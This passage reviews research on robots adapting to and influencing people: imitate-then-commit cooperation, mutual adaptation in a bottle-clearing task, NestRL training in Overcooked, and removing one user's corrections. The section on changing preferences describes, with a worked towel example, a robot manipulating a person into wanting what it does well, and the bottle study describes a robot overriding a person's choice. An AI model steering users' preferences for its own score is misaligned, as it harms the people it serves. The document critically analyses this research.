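One such assumption is that people already cooperate well with one another. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) study repeated games in which each player has private preferences. They call a population socially intelligent if each member is consistent and any two members are compatible. A consistent member earns, on average, nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against the partner's moves. Two members are compatible if together they do nearly as well as in some efficient equilibrium, a stable pair of strategies that no other stable pair improves on for both players.

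These conditions still don't guarantee that a stranger can join in. The members may use their first few moves as an arbitrary handshake, to recognise each other and signal what they want. A robot that doesn't know the handshake makes the wrong moves, and its partner switches to a cautious strategy that protects only the partner's own payoff. The robot may then never learn what the partner wanted.

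Loftin and colleagues therefore let the robot first study recordings of members playing with one another. It would be hard for the robot to learn from these recordings how to copy a member for the whole game, because the right move may depend on everything that has happened so far. With two actions per player, there are 1,024 possible histories after five rounds and about a trillion after twenty, so the recordings would cover almost none of them.

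Their solution is to imitate and then commit. The robot copies a member only for the opening rounds, until the handshake is over and the two players' average behaviour is close to an efficient outcome. It then draws a strategy calculated from that behaviour and keeps to it for the rest of the game. The strategy is chosen so that a partner who responds well can expect to earn at least about as much as before, and a consistent partner will respond nearly that well. The number of recordings needed for the guarantee still grows exponentially, but with the length of the opening instead of the whole game.

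Without consistency, a partner could punish a single copying error forever, so the robot would have to imitate perfectly. Without compatibility, the population might have settled on poor outcomes, and the robot might not learn to do better even from unlimited recordings.

This answers the impossibility result, but it requires recordings that include what each player privately wanted, which a video of two people loading a dishwasher doesn't show. It also requires people to keep responding sensibly to a robot that has stopped adapting. Loftin and colleagues themselves describe the robot's final strategy as coercive, because its partner has to adjust to it.

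### Leading people who are willing to change

Experiments with people suggest a gentler approach, in which the robot leads only those who are willing to follow. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) gives the example of a person and a robot turning a table together. If they try to turn it in opposite directions, the person may switch to the robot's direction at the next step. The person's adaptability, α, is the probability that they switch.

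In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) used this model for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick to clear two bottles from a table. The robot estimates which bottle the person is aiming for and how adaptable they are. Suppose it starts by treating 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely values of the person's adaptability, α. It then moves clearly towards the other bottle, but the person keeps steering towards their own. The probability of the person doing this is 1 − α, so Bayes' rule changes the robot's probabilities as follows.

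| Adaptability α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disagreement | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| After the person insists once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| After the person insists twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |

The robot's reward is 11 for picking up the bottle it considers better and 10 for the other, minus 0.32 for each step on which it clearly disagrees with the person. Three steps of disagreement reduce the reward by 0.96, slightly less than the one point the robot could gain by getting its way. A fourth brings the reduction to 1.28, which is more than it could gain. The robot therefore gives in quickly to someone who seems stubborn and keeps leading someone who seems likely to follow.

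Nikolaidis and colleagues had 51 people each do the task three times with one of three robots. One robot always went to the bottle it considered better, one always helped with the person's choice, and the third used the model of the person's adaptability. With the third robot, 9 of 16 people steered towards the robot's bottle in the last trial. With the robot that always helped, 15 of 17 kept to their own choice in every trial, so the robot's behaviour probably caused most of the switching.

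People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010), rating it 3.94 out of 5 on average. Trust in it did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that always helped, but with 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) reports that people in an earlier table-carrying experiment also trusted an adaptive robot more than one that ignored their adaptability (p = 0.048). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) adds a third setting, social navigation, and reports that teams in all three settings performed better than with one-way adaptation, with similar levels of trust.

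In the bottle experiment, however, the researchers asked each participant which bottle they wanted first and then defined the other one as "better." This was meant to represent cases where, for example, one bottle is too heavy for the robot to lift safely. But the bottles stood in symmetrical positions, and the advantage existed only in the robot's reward. The experiment shows that people will often follow a robot that insists, but not that they benefit from doing so.

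The model of adaptability does not distinguish between a poor strategy and a preference. If a bottle really is too heavy, the person shares the robot's goal but has chosen a poor strategy, so leading them helps. But if they simply want the left-hand bottle first, leading them overrides their preference.

### Training with partners who adapt

The bottle task has only two goals, and its designers wrote the model of adaptability by hand. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an agent with simulated partners that have learned to adapt. Its version of Overcooked has three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from each of the two cooks, who can't talk to each other. If each cook always switches to whatever the other was making, they can keep swapping recipes and never finish one.

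Training two adaptive agents together doesn't solve this, because they develop private signals. Biswas and colleagues found that pairs trained this way always succeeded together but succeeded only 18.75% of the time with partners from other runs. NestRL avoids it by training one level at a time:

- Level 0 consists of hand-designed cooks that follow a fixed plan and ignore their partner.
- Level 1 trains with level 0 and learns to work out which salad its partner is making.
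- Level 2, the finished agent, trains with level-1 cooks and learns how its own actions change what they do.

Each level's weights are frozen before the next level starts training, so no two levels can develop a signal together. This follows Loftin and Oliehoek's proposal to limit partners to those who reason only a few levels deep about each other. People may reason this way, but they may also adapt out of habit or irritation.

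The researchers tested the finished agents with new level-1 partners that could make every salad. They also retrained several earlier methods in the nested way. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

| Network design | Original training | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own | 63 | 82 |
| PACE | 56 | 83 |
| Generalist | 53 | 87 |
| LIAM | 50 | 70 |
| LIAMx | 35 | 92 |
| LILI | 44 | 68 |

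Every design improved, so most of the benefit seems to come from the training partners. NestRL's network has no clear advantage once the others train in the same way, although scores in different rows aren't strictly comparable because each design was paired with partners built with that same design. The earlier methods had succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, so a high score of that kind is weak evidence of how well a method will work with partners who adapt.

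The two levels also learned different roles. A level-1 cook usually waited to see what its partner would make, committing second in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 agent learned to lead such a partner, committing first in 79.6% of episodes. When partners could make only some of the salads, it often picked up one ingredient and held it to see how they reacted. In 61% of the cases where they couldn't use the ingredient, the agent switched to something they could make. It succeeded in 77% of episodes with these partners, compared with 41% for the best earlier method under its original training.

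Twenty-five people then played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE. They completed 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024), and rated NestRL as more adaptive. Their success also tended to rise during a round with NestRL, while it stayed flat with PACE. This is good evidence that practice with adaptive partners helps an agent cooperate with people. But PACE had its original training, so we can't tell from this study whether NestRL's network would beat a PACE agent trained the way NestRL was.

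All three salads were worth the same, so a person lost nothing by following the agent's lead. If someone had wanted the tomato and carrot salad, an agent that committed first in four episodes out of five would often have started the wrong one, and a cooperative person would have helped to finish it. The episode would still have counted as a success. Biswas and colleagues leave for future work the cases where the person privately prefers one outcome.

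### Steering people towards easier preferences

When a robot's score depends on what people want, it can raise the score by changing what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem using a model in which a person's reward function can change over time, partly in response to the system's actions. It shows that methods which wrongly assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influence that the person wouldn't want.

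Suppose a robot has to put away 100 towels for someone who likes them rolled. It rolls a towel properly 60% of the time and folds one properly 95% of the time. If it rolls them all, it can expect to please the person 60 times. If it folds them all, and the person objects to the first 20 but then gives up and comes to want folded ones, it can expect to please them 0.95 × 80 = 76 times. A robot that maximises total satisfaction, judged by what the person wants at the time of each towel, will therefore fold them all, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate anyone.

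A shorter planning horizon can remove the robot's incentive to influence the person. Over 50 towels, for example, rolling pleases the person 30 times and folding only 28.5. Carroll, Foote and colleagues likewise find that limiting how far ahead a system plans can partly reduce unwanted influence. But a short horizon also keeps the robot from taking steps that only help later, such as testing its guess on a plastic bowl before handling a crystal glass.

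Another remedy is to judge every towel by what the person wanted at the start. Folded towels then score zero, so the robot has no reason to steer the person toward folding. But the robot will keep rolling towels even if the person later decides that folded ones fit the cupboard better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each one either risked unwanted influence or was too cautious, and they concluded that there may be no straightforward solution.

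A physical robot may influence people more than a screen does. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies have found robots more persuasive than computers, and that people in healthcare settings followed instructions more readily from a robot than from a tablet. The evidence is mixed, though, as other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and its virtual counterpart. The paper also distinguishes changes that the user sets directly from changes that the robot makes after inferring what the user wants. A setting such as "roll the towels" gives the robot less room to steer the person, but the person has to know what they want and take the trouble to say so.

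There is also a case for letting an assistant influence people, because some perform a shared task badly through bias or a lack of information, and an assistant that never influenced them couldn't help them improve. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents on recordings of people playing together, none of which showed one player successfully influencing another. By combining pieces of the recorded behaviour, the agents learned to steer people towards better play, even on new tasks. A version that also modelled the person's strategy could change that strategy as well as the person's next action.

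The case for letting a robot influence a person is strongest when the person already wants the result. Players who want more soup have reason to welcome a robot that draws them towards an empty pot, and a person with a weak back may be glad if the robot keeps taking the heavy pans. The case is much weaker for towels, where no shared score makes folding better than rolling. But a robot often can't tell from behaviour alone whether the person wants the result. It could usually find out by asking, and if it explained why it was trying to lead, the person could at least refuse.

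### When one person's corrections affect another

When people share a robot, what one person teaches it can also change how it behaves towards the others. If one person teaches it to carry objects low, the next person will be correcting a robot that already does so. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested whether an engineer can later remove one person's influence, for example because that person has moved out or taught the robot something harmful.

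The experiments used two simulated tasks, carrying an object through a gap in a wall and controlling a three-jointed arm. Three scripted users took turns correcting the robot in four sessions each, and the robot's network trained on the corrections after every session. Removing a user was meant to leave the robot as it would have been if that user had never taken part. In simulation, the researchers could produce that robot by rerunning the experiment without the user.

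The result depended on how people corrected the robot. Some simulated users took over the controls and finished the attempt themselves. Others only nudged the robot, so that the recorded action was a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − w) × robot's action + w × person's preferred action.

Suppose Ann has taught the robot to carry a cup 10 cm above the table, and it would have carried it at 16 cm without her. Ben prefers 20 cm and nudges the cup 30% of the way there (w = 0.3), so the robot records his correction as 13 cm. Without Ann's teaching, it would have recorded 17.2 cm. Deleting all of Ann's corrections doesn't change Ben's, which still includes 4.2 of the 6 cm by which she had lowered the cup.

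When users took over completely, their recorded actions were their own, and the engineer could remove one user by repeating the other users' training sessions in the original order. The result was as close to the goal as random variation in training allowed. Training on all the remaining corrections at once failed, mainly because it lost the order of the sessions. When users nudged the robot 20% to 60% of the way, no tested method reached the goal. Even rebuilding the corrections from the scripted users' true preferences failed, because the removed user had also affected which situations the others saw and corrected.

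Even when each user had a separate part of the network, deleting one user's part reduced the simulated arm's success rate from 76% to 2%, because training had made the parts depend on one another. A written profile of stated preferences, like the ones CarryOn keeps, should be easier to delete, but it can't record everything a person teaches by moving the arm.

Pathak and Krishna also tried continuing to train without a harmful user who preferred a different gap in the wall. When all the remaining users opposed the habit the robot had learned from that user, it shrank to 15% of its original size after eight more rounds and then stopped fading, because training kept reusing the old corrections. Deleting those corrections reduced it to about 2%. Replaying the training log without each user in turn identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users whose preferences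 were random, this method ranked their influence no better than counting their corrections did. The log contains everyone's corrections, so the engineer has to delete it too after the removal.

The networks were small, the effects were only slightly larger than the variation between training runs, and the scripted users were perfectly consistent. Real people mix nudges with takeovers and contradict themselves, which would probably make removal harder.

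Someone who lives alone with a robot and changes their mind could have a similar problem. Their old corrections would stay in the training data and keep pulling the robot back towards the person's old preferences, though Pathak and Krishna did not test this. The robot could delete any old correction that a new one contradicts, but it would first have to work out whether the person has changed their mind or is only making an exception.
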